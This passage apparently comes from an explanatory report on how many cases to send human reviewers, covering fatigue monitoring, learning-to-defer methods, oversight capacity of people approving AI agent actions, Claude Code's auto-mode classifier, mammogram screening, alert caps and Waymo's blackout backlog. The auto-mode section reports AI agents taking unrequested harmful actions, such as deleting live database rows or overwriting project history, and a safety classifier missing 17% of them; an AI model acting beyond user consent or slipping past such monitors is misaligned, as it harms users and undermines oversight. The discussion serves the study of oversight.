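| 7 | 9 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 10 (alarm) |

No single day comes near the control chart's limit of 12, but the cumulative sum reaches 10 on the eighth day. If the true rate rises to 7%, the cumulative sum takes an average of about ten working days to raise an alarm, compared with about 21 for the control chart. With these settings, either method gives one analyst a false alarm roughly once in 230 working days. A team of ten would get one about once a month, so an alarm alone is not a reason to discipline anyone.

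An alarm shows that the analyst's reviews have changed, but a new model or an easier queue could also cause this. To make the chart more specific to fatigue, the bank could count the very short reviews among her last 25 alerts before lunch each day, subtract the number among her first 25 afterwards, and track the difference. A better model should change both counts by similar amounts, whereas fatigue that lunch relieves should raise only the count before lunch. The bank should compare the difference with her usual one rather than zero, because people may normally speed up during a session, as the mammogram readers did.

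When the alarm goes off, the bank can first check whether the model, the queue or the mix of alerts changed at about that time. If none did, it can offer the analyst longer breaks for a few weeks and add seeded errors before and after them. To attribute the problem to fatigue, the bank would need to see her catch more of the seeded errors after breaks than before them. Reviews that only look more careful would not be enough, since the mammogram readers also slowed down after resting without finding significantly more cancers.

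## How many cases to send to reviewers

Longer breaks or a shorter queue can help a tired analyst. The bank's threshold of 0.70 does not depend on how good the analysts are or how many alerts they have already decided that day.

Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, trains a system to choose, case by case, whether to decide itself or hand the case to a person. The basic rule is to refer a case if

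chance that the reviewer is right ≥ chance that the system is right

Suppose the bank's scores are accurate probabilities of fraud. If the system refuses a payment that scores 0.83, it has an 83% chance of being right. If analysts are right about 90% of such payments, the payment should go to an analyst. A payment that scores 0.98 is more suspicious, but if analysts are right about only 95% of those, the system should refuse it without review. The rule also sends analysts some payments that the threshold would let through. If the system releases a payment that scores 0.45, it has only a 55% chance of being right, and an analyst could easily do better.

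Older methods refer the cases the system is least sure of, even if a person would also be guessing. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, credit a 2018 paper by Madras and others with bringing the person's own errors into the choice of which cases to refer.

The basic rule ignores the cost of review. If an investigation costs £3 and a wrong decision costs £150, as before, the analyst has to be at least two percentage points more likely to be right than the system for review to be worthwhile. On the payment that scores 0.83, her accuracy of 90% is seven points higher than the system's, which is worth £10.50. If fatigue cuts her accuracy to 84%, the advantage is worth only £1.50, less than the cost of the investigation, so the system should decide.

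How many cases to send a reviewer depends on how accurate she is when she can see the system's proposal. A reviewer who approves every proposal is exactly as accurate as the system, so sending her cases does not improve accuracy.

### Fraud alerts with a limit on each analyst

If one analyst is better than the system and all her colleagues on every case, the basic rule sends her every case. Alves and colleagues designed DeCCaF, short for "deferral under cost and capacity constraints", to prevent this. One model estimates how likely the system is to be right about an alert, and another estimates the same for each analyst, using past alerts that were each decided by only one analyst. A solver then assigns a batch of alerts, such as a day's worth, to maximize the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's limit. The models give more weight to more serious mistakes.

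Assigning a batch of alerts together can produce more correct decisions than giving each alert in turn to the best person available. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one of two alerts. Ana has a 95% chance of deciding the first correctly, and Ben has a 90% chance. On the second, Ana has a 90% chance and Ben has a 60% chance. If Ana gets the first alert because she is better at it, Ben gets the second, and they make 1.55 correct decisions on average. Swapping the alerts raises the average to 1.80.

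Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on artificial bank account applications, with nine simulated fraud analysts. They report that it cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one scenario, where a missed fraud cost 1 and a wrongly rejected customer 0.057, the cost per 100 alerts was 3.40 with DeCCaF, 3.63 with an earlier method that assigned alerts one at a time, 4.0 with random assignment and 4.58 with no analysts. DeCCaF did significantly better than the earlier method in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment, and its estimates of which analyst would be right were no better than chance.

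The experiment doesn't show how many alerts people should review, because its design fixed the number. The nine simulated analysts and the system each had to take about a tenth of the alerts, so the analysts decided about 90% of them. The experiment also didn't model fatigue. The analysts' errors depended on the alert but not on how many alerts they had already seen.

DeCCaF could also distort the measures discussed earlier. If it gives the hardest alerts to the best analyst, her error rate would rise even though she was working as well as ever. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving each analyst some randomly chosen alerts and judging performance on those.

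### A reviewer who gets worse with every case

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop the assumption that reviewers are equally good all day. In their method, called FALCON, accuracy first rises as the reviewer warms up and then falls with each further case. After the peak, it follows the curve

accuracy after *n* cases = base + (peak − base) ÷ (1 + *e*^(*k* × (*n* − *m*)))

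where *k* sets how steep the fall is and *m* is the number of cases at which accuracy is halfway between the peak and the base. One of their example curves starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and falls towards 50%, with a *k* of 0.09. In a session of 200 cases, the peak would come at the fifth case and the halfway point at the hundredth.

| Cases reviewed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 60 | 94% |
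| 80 | 89% |
| 90 | 82% |
| 110 | 63% |
| 140 | 51% |

FALCON keeps a count of the reviewer's cases, which rises by one with each referral and stays the same when the system decides. Each referral leaves the reviewer slightly worse at later cases. The basic rule would refer a case on which she is one point better than the system, but FALCON can learn to leave that case to the system and save her for one on which she is twenty points better.

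FALCON learns by trial and error, with a reward for each correct decision and penalties for referring too many or too few cases. With limits of 55% and 65%, for instance, people end up deciding about 60% of cases. An employer therefore still has to choose what share of cases people should decide. FALCON then chooses which cases to refer and when in the session to do so.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on sets of images, averaging accuracy across referral rates from zero to 100%. FALCON scored 74.0% on everyday pictures, against 71.0% for the best earlier method, and 84.1% against 83.2% on slides of colon tissue. Its lead depended on how quickly reviewers tired. When all the methods had trained on the same fatigue pattern, FALCON led by 0.8 points with reviewers who stayed above 80% accuracy and by 5.0 points with reviewers whose accuracy fell quickly. With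 the steady reviewers, splitting cases between reviewer and system was no better than leaving them all to one of the two.

The reviewers in these comparisons were all simulated. They made errors at random, regardless of how hard a case was, and every case tired them equally. They also couldn't recover before the next session, so FALCON couldn't wait while someone took a break. Zhang and colleagues did test one decline measured in real people. It came from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which the share of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 cases, and FALCON again did best. But the much larger English study described earlier found no significant change in cancer detection over 200 cases. If that is typical, most of FALCON's advantage would disappear.

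### Using the reviewer's recent results

FALCON counts referrals regardless of whether the reviewer is exhausted or still doing well. Mou and colleagues' method, EDA-L2D, instead records whether the reviewer was right once the outcome of a referred case is known. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next, combines that record with the new case and selects who should handle it.

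In the main test, EDA-L2D worked with simulated reviewers whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real online workers labelling pictures. It reached accuracies of 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8% with the three, compared with 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% for a standard method that ignored time. When Mou and colleagues replayed each worker's 200 actual answers instead, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last could easily be chance. In a test on abusive tweets, where the reviewers' accuracy followed invented patterns of decline and improvement, the gains were between 0.9 and 1.4 points.

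Mou and colleagues also simulated a radiologist reading chest X-rays over a working week. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average score rose from 0.79 to 0.84. The shape of the simulated radiologist's decline came from real trainees, but the researchers exaggerated the decline to make the methods easier to tell apart.

Tracking whether reviewers were right during the test helped surprisingly little. Without feedback on the picture labellers' answers, the system lost at most 0.36 points. It had already learned in training when in the session each labeller tended to do badly, and the labellers repeated that pattern in the test. Feedback helped more when a labeller departed from the usual pattern, but even when a labeller's accuracy suddenly dropped by 15 points, it added only 0.58 points.

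This is fairly good news for the bank, because seeded errors are scarce and customers' complaints arrive after a much longer delay than the ten cases used in the main test of late feedback. If it has enough known errors, the bank might do nearly as well by using months of records to learn how each analyst's accuracy usually changes during a shift.

Once a system stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it can't detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending her a case to check. They warn that employers could use records of reviewers' fatigue to monitor staff, and want the records used only to decide who handles a case.

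### When more review catches less

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simpler model to argue that sending a reviewer more cases can make a system less safe. A program scores each action that an AI agent proposes and either allows it or refers it to a person. The person notices every dangerous action among the first *C* cases and then gets steadily worse:

reliability at case *n* = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*)

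If *C* is 50, reliability is 80% at the sixtieth case and reaches its minimum of 20% at the ninetieth.

On a hypothetical day with 200 proposed actions, ten are dangerous. The program could refer the 60 that look riskiest, which include eight of the dangerous ones. If these 60 arrive in random order, the reviewer's average reliability is 98%, and she catches about 7.9 of the eight. If the program refers all 200, she sees all ten dangerous actions, but her average reliability is 48% and she catches about 4.8.

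This result depends mainly on how steeply the reviewer declines, as the table shows by changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Caught if 60 are referred | Caught if all 200 are referred |
|---|---|---|
| Turan's decline, random order | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| A decline one tenth as steep | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| The program picks the 60 at random | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| The 60 riskiest come first | 7.9 | 8.4 |

With the gentler decline, the reviewer is still 70% reliable at the two-hundredth case and should see every case. The same is true if the program can't identify which actions are risky.

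The last row matters for a bank, which can rank its alerts by risk. Extra alerts at the end of the queue then don't affect the review of the important ones, although they still take time and probably produce false alarms. Someone supervising an agent has to answer prompts in the order they arrive, so Turan's argument applies better in that case.

Turan's own simulation used 125 proposed actions, most of them deliberately difficult. When *C* was 50, the best policy sent 72% of the actions to reviewers and let through 22% of the dangerous ones, while sending every action let through 39%. When *C* was 10, the best policy sent 64% and let through 56% of the dangerous ones, compared with 69% for sending every action. Even the best policies sent most actions to reviewers, because the scoring program was poor at distinguishing dangerous actions from safe ones.

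Turan says the model's result follows from an assumed decline and is not a finding about people. Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so he treats his figures for missed dangers as minimums. His labels for which actions were dangerous are also debatable, because he assigned them himself and three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately with one another.

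He excludes bank fraud from his argument because a bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, so it can measure how well people and software do and use whichever is better. This is too optimistic about refused payments, because the bank may never learn whether it was right to refuse them.

The decline that Turan's model assumes is also not much like the measured ones. In the model, a reviewer goes from catching everything to catching a fifth within 40 cases, whereas in the Norwegian mammogram study, detected cancers fell by about 5% over 100 cases. The decline among testers who approved an agent's commands was closer to the model's, with the share they refused falling from 17% to 5%. But a reviewer who catches 17% when fresh would find fewer than two of the ten dangerous actions however many actions the program referred, so shortening her queue would not help much.

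### Fewer prompts for programmers

Anthropic has cut the number of cases people review by much more than Turan's model would imply. In Claude Code's auto mode, the default since August 2026 on most individual and team plans, software approves nearly all the agent's actions.

Anthropic describes three levels of check. The agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project folder without asking, because the user can see and undo those changes. A classifier examines most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages. It first applies a quick filter, then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions, the filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and 0.4% remained blocked after the second step.

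Auto mode also suspends the broad rules that many users had written to let the agent run almost anything, so it checks more of those users' commands than before.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, and sometimes it asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20 mistaken blocks. When the prompts return, the agent has therefore probably kept attempting something questionable, and the user has more reason than usual to read them.

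The classifier missed 17% of the 52 actions in which the agent had really gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as having the user's consent. For example, a user who asked the agent to tidy up a proposed change had not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Under the basic rule of learning to defer, these are the cases to refer, because only the user knows what she meant.

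Anthropic also compared harm in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, judging how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

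That difference is hard to interpret because the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose ten sessions in each mode contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the amount of harm was the same. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence that the classifier catches more than a typical user does.

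Anthropic calls the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request properly, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In October 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the same kinds of plan.

### One reader instead of two

The evidence for cutting human work is stronger in breast screening, where a Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, as is normal. In the other, software scored the risk of cancer, used the score to send the mammograms to one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas for the readers, according to Lund University, where the trial's lead author works.

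The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader and that the number of readings fell by 44%. Of every 100 examinations, about 90 needed one reading and ten needed two, which makes about 110 readings instead of 200.

Despite the smaller workload, screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for two readers without it, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. But a higher detection rate can include cancers that would never have caused harm, so the trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening. The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), reports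 12% fewer interval cancers with the software. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed only to show that the software was not clearly worse. The ASCO Post reports that screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups and found a larger share of the cancers with the software.

The trial can't show that radiologists did better because they had less to read. The software also marked suspicious areas, and the marks alone could explain the extra cancers found. They might even have hidden some harm from the loss of a reader. The review of over-detection describes similar results in Denmark, where radiologists did a third less reading after AI was introduced, found more cancers and had fewer false positives. Most of the Danish screening examinations in an earlier comparison had also had two readers.

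Unlike auto mode, MASAI had a radiologist examine every woman's mammograms. It therefore supports removing a second check from low-risk cases, which is a much smaller step than removing the only check.

### Alerts capped to fit the staff

U.S. Bank, a large American bank, shows what can go wrong when an employer reduces referrals without checking what it misses. Its software monitored transactions for signs of money laundering and raised alerts for staff to investigate. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, from 2009 to 2014 the bank capped the number of alerts to suit its staffing, when it should have set thresholds by risk, and deliberately hid this from its main regulator. The department charged that, partly because of the caps, the bank failed to investigate and report substantial numbers of suspicious transactions.

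In announcing a $185 million penalty, FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury agency that enforces the reporting rules, said the bank had capped alerts "rather than invest resources to investigate suspicious activity". FinCEN and three other authorities imposed penalties totalling $613 million, which also covered other failures, according to the law firm memo Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018).

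A cap on alerts, like the capacity limit in DeCCaF, matches the number of cases to what the staff can handle. U.S. Bank's investigators may well have done better work on the alerts they got than they would have on a longer list. But in DeCCaF the system decides the cases that people don't see, and its accuracy has been measured. At U.S. Bank, suspicious transactions beyond the cap went ahead without an alert. The bank was also legally required to report suspicious transactions, even when it was short of staff.

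An employer that lowers its referral rate can check a random sample of the cases it no longer refers. In the earlier example, 49,000 payments a day went through without review. If analysts investigate 300 of them and find no wrong decisions, then at 95% confidence the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 490 errors a day. A sample of 3,000 with no errors would lower that limit to about 49 a day. At six minutes per case, checking the larger sample would take 300 hours, so the bank would have to spread the work over several weeks.

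### Fewer checks or better ones

Turan's model treats the reviewer's decline as fixed and adjusts the number of cases, but an employer can also reduce the decline. If a break after every 50 cases fully restored Turan's reviewer, she would catch all ten dangerous actions among the 200, compared with 7.9 if the program referred only 60. Four fresh reviewers with 50 cases each would also catch all ten. Under the model's assumptions, the safest policy is to refer every case to rested reviewers.

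It also takes the most reviewing. The extra 140 reviews catch about two more dangerous actions, or one for every 65 reviews. If a review takes ten seconds, preventing one harmful command takes 11 minutes, which is well worth it if the command could destroy a week's work. If a review takes six minutes and costs £3, preventing one wrong decision takes six and a half hours and costs £195, more than the £150 the bank would lose. An employer could reasonably hire more staff in the first case and choose fewer checks in the second.

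These calculations assume that a rested reviewer catches every harmful command. If she catches 17%, as the testers did early in their sessions, the 140 extra reviews prevent about one harmful command per 400 reviews, so preventing each one takes more than an hour of reading prompts. Rest and extra staff then achieve little until each check improves, for example through clearer prompts or, as Mitchell and colleagues favour, by requiring people to decide before they see the system's answer.

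Sending reviewers fewer cases can improve their checks. In Turan's example, 5% of the 200 actions are dangerous, compared with 13% of the 60 riskiest. People miss fewer errors when errors are more common, and the reviewer also has more time for each case. But she gets less practice with ordinary cases, and she never sees a new kind of error that the system scores as safe. Regularly sending her a random sample of low-scoring cases would help with both problems.

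The right number of cases depends heavily on how fast reviewers' detection rates fall, which none of these models measured. Turan calls for a study with real reviewers, and the bank could run a rough version by randomly assigning an analyst either 60 or 200 alerts each day, with seeded errors in random places. If her detection rate fell from 98% to 48%, as in Turan's model, a total of about nine seeded errors for each queue length would probably be enough to show it. With 2% of alerts seeded, that would take about eight days of 60 alerts and three days of 200. A fall as small as the one in the Norwegian mammogram study would take years to detect, but it would give the bank little reason to shorten the queue.

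## Dividing the work among reviewers

After a bank decides how many alerts people should see, it has to divide them among its analysts. Suppose two analysts get 60 alerts each in an eight-hour shift. One reviews card payments, which take three minutes each, and the other reviews new business accounts, which take seven. The first works for 180 minutes and the second for 420, so their utilisation is 37.5% and 87.5% of the paid shift.

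The two analysts have 600 minutes of work in total, so splitting the time equally would give each of them 300 minutes, or 62.5%. The bank could move 17 of the business account alerts to the first analyst. She would then have 77 alerts and her colleague 43, and each would work for about 300 minutes.

Her colleague would still have only hard judgements. If both analysts get 2% of card payments and 20% of business accounts wrong, the colleague's error rate is 20% and the first analyst's is about 6%, although they are equally good. Giving each analyst 30 alerts of each kind would equalise the number of alerts, the time they take and their difficulty.

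Equal minutes can be a poor goal when the alerts are alike and one analyst works faster. If she takes three minutes per alert and her colleague takes seven, equal minutes would give her 84 of the 120 alerts and her colleague 36, so she would decide more than twice as many cases for the same pay. If she is faster because she skims, the bank would also be sending most of its alerts to the less careful analyst. It is safer to estimate minutes from the whole team's times for each kind of alert than from each analyst's own average.

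Review time also doesn't measure distress. A content moderator might take twenty seconds to remove either a video of a beating or an advertisement. A team that balances only review time could give one person all the violent videos, so it should also count those videos and limit how many each person sees in a day. The limit protects the moderators who would otherwise see the most, but it means more people have to watch violent videos.

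### Who gets the next case

Employers can assign cases in four main ways. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have measured speed more often than accuracy, so the accuracy column below is based mostly on reasoning.

| Rule | Load | Accuracy | Comparing reviewers' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation: reviewers take cases in a fixed order | Fairly even over a day, less so within an hour | Ignores who is best at what | Easy, because everyone gets a similar mix |
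| Least-loaded first: the next case goes to whoever has the fewest open | Even, if open cases reflect real work | Ignores who is best at what | Handling times may be misleading |
| By skill | Heaviest for the best reviewers, unless capped | Probably highest at first | Needs adjustment for difficulty |
| Reviewer's own choice | Depends on what people pick | Hard cases may wait until people are tired | Very difficult |

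Rotation divides the work fairly evenly. If three-minute and seven-minute alerts are equally common and arrive in random order, an analyst's 60 alerts typically take 285 to 315 minutes.

*The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (Song, Tucker and Murrell, 2013) describes an emergency department in northern California that adopted rotation to stop doctors from choosing easier patients. A triage nurse assigned doctors in a set order, however many patients each already had. This made the assignment nearly random, which a bank also needs to compare its analysts fairly. But the nurse kept to the order even when one doctor had patients waiting and another had a free bed and no patient for it. Doctors made rare exceptions, such as when one got three critical patients in a row and his colleagues took two.

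Assigning cases to the least busy person gives people a reason to look busy. Chan (2016), in *Teamwork and Moral Hazard*, compared two systems in another emergency department, where the same doctors worked under both. In one, a triage nurse assigned each patient to a doctor. The nurse could see how many patients each doctor had but knew less than the doctors did about how much work those patients involved. In the other, two doctors in the same area divided the patients between themselves.

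Under the nurse's system, doctors kept patients longer when they expected more work to arrive, which Chan calls "foot-dragging". In a 2014 draft, he reports that doctors were 11% to 15% faster when they divided the patients themselves. He found no difference in the quality of care or in what the doctors ordered, which suggests that doctors under the nurse's system were simply discharging patients late. They delayed discharges less when a colleague worked beside them.

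A fraud analyst usually has only one alert open, so she has less opportunity to work slowly on purpose. But if the software sends new alerts to whoever has the fewest open, she can delay the next one by keeping the current one open. Her handling times would then rise when the queue was long, and her manager could mistake this for fatigue.

Assigning alerts by skill, as in the DeCCaF system described earlier, should produce more correct decisions as long as the bank knows who is good at what. It can also make differences in skill permanent, because analysts who get only easy alerts have little chance to improve. *Task Selection and Workload* (2020) offers some support for this from six years of emergency department records. Doctors who took on easier patients gained less speed with experience than those who took on harder ones.

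The same records show that the doctors picked easier patients as their workload rose. Their output per shift seemed higher, but it was lower once the researchers adjusted for the complexity of the patients. A bank that judges analysts by how many alerts they close would therefore reward them for picking easier alerts.

The researchers also ran a laboratory experiment and concluded that fatigue partly caused the preference for easy tasks. That finding would be directly relevant here, but three of the four authors told Many Co-Authors, a project that records who handled the data in joint papers, that they had never had access to the experiment's raw data. The doubt this raises about the experiment does not extend to the field study, because the fourth author did not work on the hospital data.

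Choosing which case to do next also takes time. *Discretionary Task Ordering* analyses 2.4 million radiological diagnoses in a service that assigned images to doctors' queues at random. Doctors often changed the order, either to group similar images or to do the quickest ones first. Both habits made them less productive, especially doing the quickest first. But when similar images happened to arrive together, doctors became more productive, so the loss seems to come from the effort of rearranging the list. A bank could have its software group similar alerts, so that reviewers get the benefit of grouping without having to rearrange the list themselves.

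The doctors in Chan's study also had a choice, yet they worked faster. They decided between the two of them who should take a patient, and each knew how busy the other really was. The radiologists were rearranging their own lists, which gave them no such information to use. Analysts might similarly work better if they could swap alerts with a colleague but took their own from the top of the list.

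### One queue or ten

Analysts can share one queue, as in the earlier queueing formula, or each have their own. With separate queues, an alert can wait behind a slow case while another analyst has nothing to do. The formula gives the size of this effect for ten analysts at 90% utilisation with six-minute cases.

| Arrangement | Mean wait |
|---|---|
| Ten separate queues | 54 minutes |
| Five queues, each shared by two analysts | 26 minutes |
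| Two queues, each shared by five analysts | 9 minutes |
| One queue shared by all ten | 4 minutes |

The first figure assumes that alerts reach the ten queues at random. Strict rotation spaces them more evenly and would cut the wait to about 28 minutes, which is still seven times as long as in the shared queue.

These calculations assume that people work equally fast in either arrangement, but some evidence suggests that they slow down when they share a queue. The California emergency department switched from a shared queue to separate ones in 2008. Before the change, patients waited in a common pool until a bed became free, and only then got a doctor. Afterwards, the nurse assigned each patient a doctor on arrival. Each doctor had six beds and could see on screen who was waiting for them.

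In the published version of the study, separate queues reduced the average length of stay by 17%, or 39 minutes for a typical patient of medium severity, compared with a part of the department where the system had not changed. Waits also fell by 9%, or four minutes. The 2013 draft reports no significant change in how often doctors ordered X-rays or admitted patients, and deaths in the department became less common. The shorter stays therefore do not seem to have come from worse care.

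The result challenges the formula less than it appears to, because the department's old queue never sent the next patient to whichever doctor was free. Both systems rotated patients among doctors. Song and colleagues attribute the result to doctors taking more ownership of their patients and beds and managing the flow better. A fraud analyst has no beds to free up, and most of her alerts need nobody else's work. Ownership might help more with long investigations, where someone has to keep chasing a customer or another bank for an answer.

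Checkout work is simpler and gives a cleaner comparison. In *Impact of Queue Configuration on Service Time*, Wang and Zhou used video and till records from a Shanghai supermarket that had both shared and separate queues. When the queues were equally long, cashiers who shared one took 10.7% longer per customer than those with their own. Shared queues tended to be longer, which made cashiers hurry and reduced the overall slowdown to 6.86%. A cashier who works faster in a shared queue gets more customers, and Wang and Zhou attribute the slowdown mainly to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the work.

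Laboratory evidence for the slowdown has not held up well. In *Humans Are Not Machines* (2018), Shunko, Niederhoff and Rosokha had each participant play one of four cashiers, with software playing the others, and move sliders to match the prices of five groceries. In the online version, the median time per customer was 15.6 seconds with separate queues and 18.0 with a shared one. *Replication Report for "Humans Are Not Machines"* (Long and Tong, 2023) describes two larger repetitions, with 246 and 252 people. The medians for separate and shared queues were 21.7 and 21.9 seconds in the first, and 24.6 and 24.2 in the second. Neither difference was significant. However, by a rough calculation from their margins of error, the two repetitions together could still have missed a slowdown of about 10%.

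A slowdown of that size would matter in a busy team. At 90% utilisation, the supermarket's 6.86% slowdown would raise the wait in the shared queue from 4 minutes to about 14. A slowdown of just under 10% would raise it to 54 minutes, the same as with separate queues, because it would push the analysts' utilisation to almost 99%. At 70% utilisation, even a 10.7% slowdown would leave the wait at about one minute, compared with 14 minutes in separate queues.

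A bank with some spare capacity should therefore have its analysts share a queue. If it worries about loafing, it can split them into two groups of five, which keeps most of the benefit and makes it easier for analysts to see who is working.

### Breaks, rotation and the end of a shift

Breaks are easier to justify for comfort than for accuracy. In *Influence of Intraoperative Active and Passive Breaks in Simulated Minimally Invasive Procedures*, surgical participants did six simulated tasks with and without breaks. Breaks made no difference to performance on any task, yet 17 participants (81%) felt that resting had improved their physical performance, and 62% felt this when the breaks included exercise. An employer that relied on such opinions would have wrongly concluded that breaks improved performance, though staff comfort is a good reason for breaks in itself.

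Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that rules require a break every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage security. They also describe a field study in which baggage screeners who could stop when they wanted, within a 60-minute limit, detected the same share of planted threats as those working the usual 20-minute sessions.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting mammogram readers choose how long their sessions last, because readers' accuracy improved as a session went on. Interrupting them might even do harm. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the recall rates at the start of a session and at the 200th case amounts to 28,400 unnecessary recalls.

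But these readers and screeners could stop when they felt tired, so the results do not show that people can safely go without breaks. They also do not cover work at a pace set by someone else. In the other airport studies and the simulated air traffic task described earlier, performance fell during fast, unbroken work. A bank could reasonably let its analysts decide when to rest, provided the queue always leaves them time to do so.

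Air traffic control has a longer history of planned rosters, but *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review, says that research on how long to work without a break appears contradictory, perhaps because the jobs differ. It cites an index that estimates risk from the type and length of a shift, the number of consecutive shifts, the minutes since the last break and the length of breaks. The index's developers noted that fatigue and risk follow different trends over working hours. The roster that leaves people feeling least tired may therefore not be the one with the fewest incidents.

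None of these studies tested task rotation, moving people between kinds of work. Rotation should reduce monotony and spread distressing cases among more people. It may also slow reviewers down, since doctors in the radiology data worked faster when similar images arrived together. If so, an analyst who switches from card payments to business accounts every two hours will lose less speed than one who switches with every alert. It is unknown whether she would also catch more errors, but a bank could study this by randomising the order of the blocks and seeding errors in each.

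Long shifts may reduce accuracy, as the trainee radiologists' reports suggested, but people also behave differently near the end of a shift for reasons other than fatigue. In *The Efficiency of Slacking Off*, Chan found that emergency doctors accepted fewer patients as the end of their shift approached. They also spent less time on the patients they accepted, whose care cost the hospital more. He concludes that accepting fewer patients was close to the best available compromise, because a doctor who takes a patient late has a strong incentive to rush.

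An analyst who hurries through her last alerts may likewise just want to go home. If she speeds up before five o'clock on days when her shift ends at five, but not on days when it ends at seven, tiredness is probably not the cause. The bank can reduce the problem by overlapping shifts and giving difficult alerts to analysts who have just arrived.

### When the queue outruns the team

Dividing the work differently does not help when there is more of it than the reviewers can handle. Suppose ten analysts together can review 100 alerts an hour, and a wave of fraud produces 150 an hour for four hours. By the end, 200 alerts are waiting. If one automated decision in twenty is wrong, as on the bank's example day, about ten of those 200 are wrong. The bank has four main choices.

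| Policy | Result after four hours | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold every decision until someone checks it | A new alert waits two hours | Customers whose payments are held |
| Let the system decide the excess unchecked | About ten wrong decisions take effect | Customers wrongly refused, and whoever pays for the frauds released |
| Check a random two thirds of alerts | About ten wrong decisions take effect | The same people, but chosen by chance |
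| Slow the system, so that it handles a third fewer payments | No wait and no unchecked alerts | All customers, including those whose payments needed no check |

Most queues hold unreviewed decisions by default, which leaves a backlog after the emergency ends. If alerts fall back to 70 an hour, the team can reduce the backlog by only 30 an hour and needs almost seven hours to clear it. The analysts would probably start hurrying long before then, in effect letting some decisions through unchecked, with no record of which ones.

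Letting the system decide may be less risky than it sounds. If the analysts had reviewed the 200 extra alerts as well as they did on the example day, about ten wrong decisions would still have taken effect, most of them false alarms. The unchecked errors are worse only if they do more harm than those false alarms would have. At U.S. Bank, where the extra alerts concerned possible money laundering, the unchecked errors probably did do more harm, much of it to the public.

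Random sampling lets through as many errors as leaving the excess unchecked, but the bank can use the sample to estimate how many. Checking the riskiest alerts first should catch more errors, and checking a small random sample of the rest would show what the ranking misses.

The right choice also depends on the effects of delaying a decision. A held payment mostly inconveniences the payer and the recipient, but a stationary car can block a street. On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and the software sometimes asks a person to confirm before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

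The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, gives a more serious account. More than 1,500 of the taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power failure. Waymo had meant the checks as a precaution, but much of the disruption from waiting for them affected people who had never ordered a taxi.

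Adding enough staff for an ordinary busy day would not have solved this. The queueing formula assumes that cases arrive independently, but the power failure raised the same question for many cars at once. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car, which makes it hard to judge how much spare capacity there was.

Waymo eventually slowed the system by pausing its service, which shifted the burden to its passengers and the company. It has since given the cars more information about power failures so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, and says it has added a way to handle the most urgent problems first. If a car now misjudges a junction without requesting confirmation, its passengers and other road users bear the consequences. Waymo's account does not include how often its staff's answers changed what a car did, so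 nobody outside the company can tell how much protection the checks provided.
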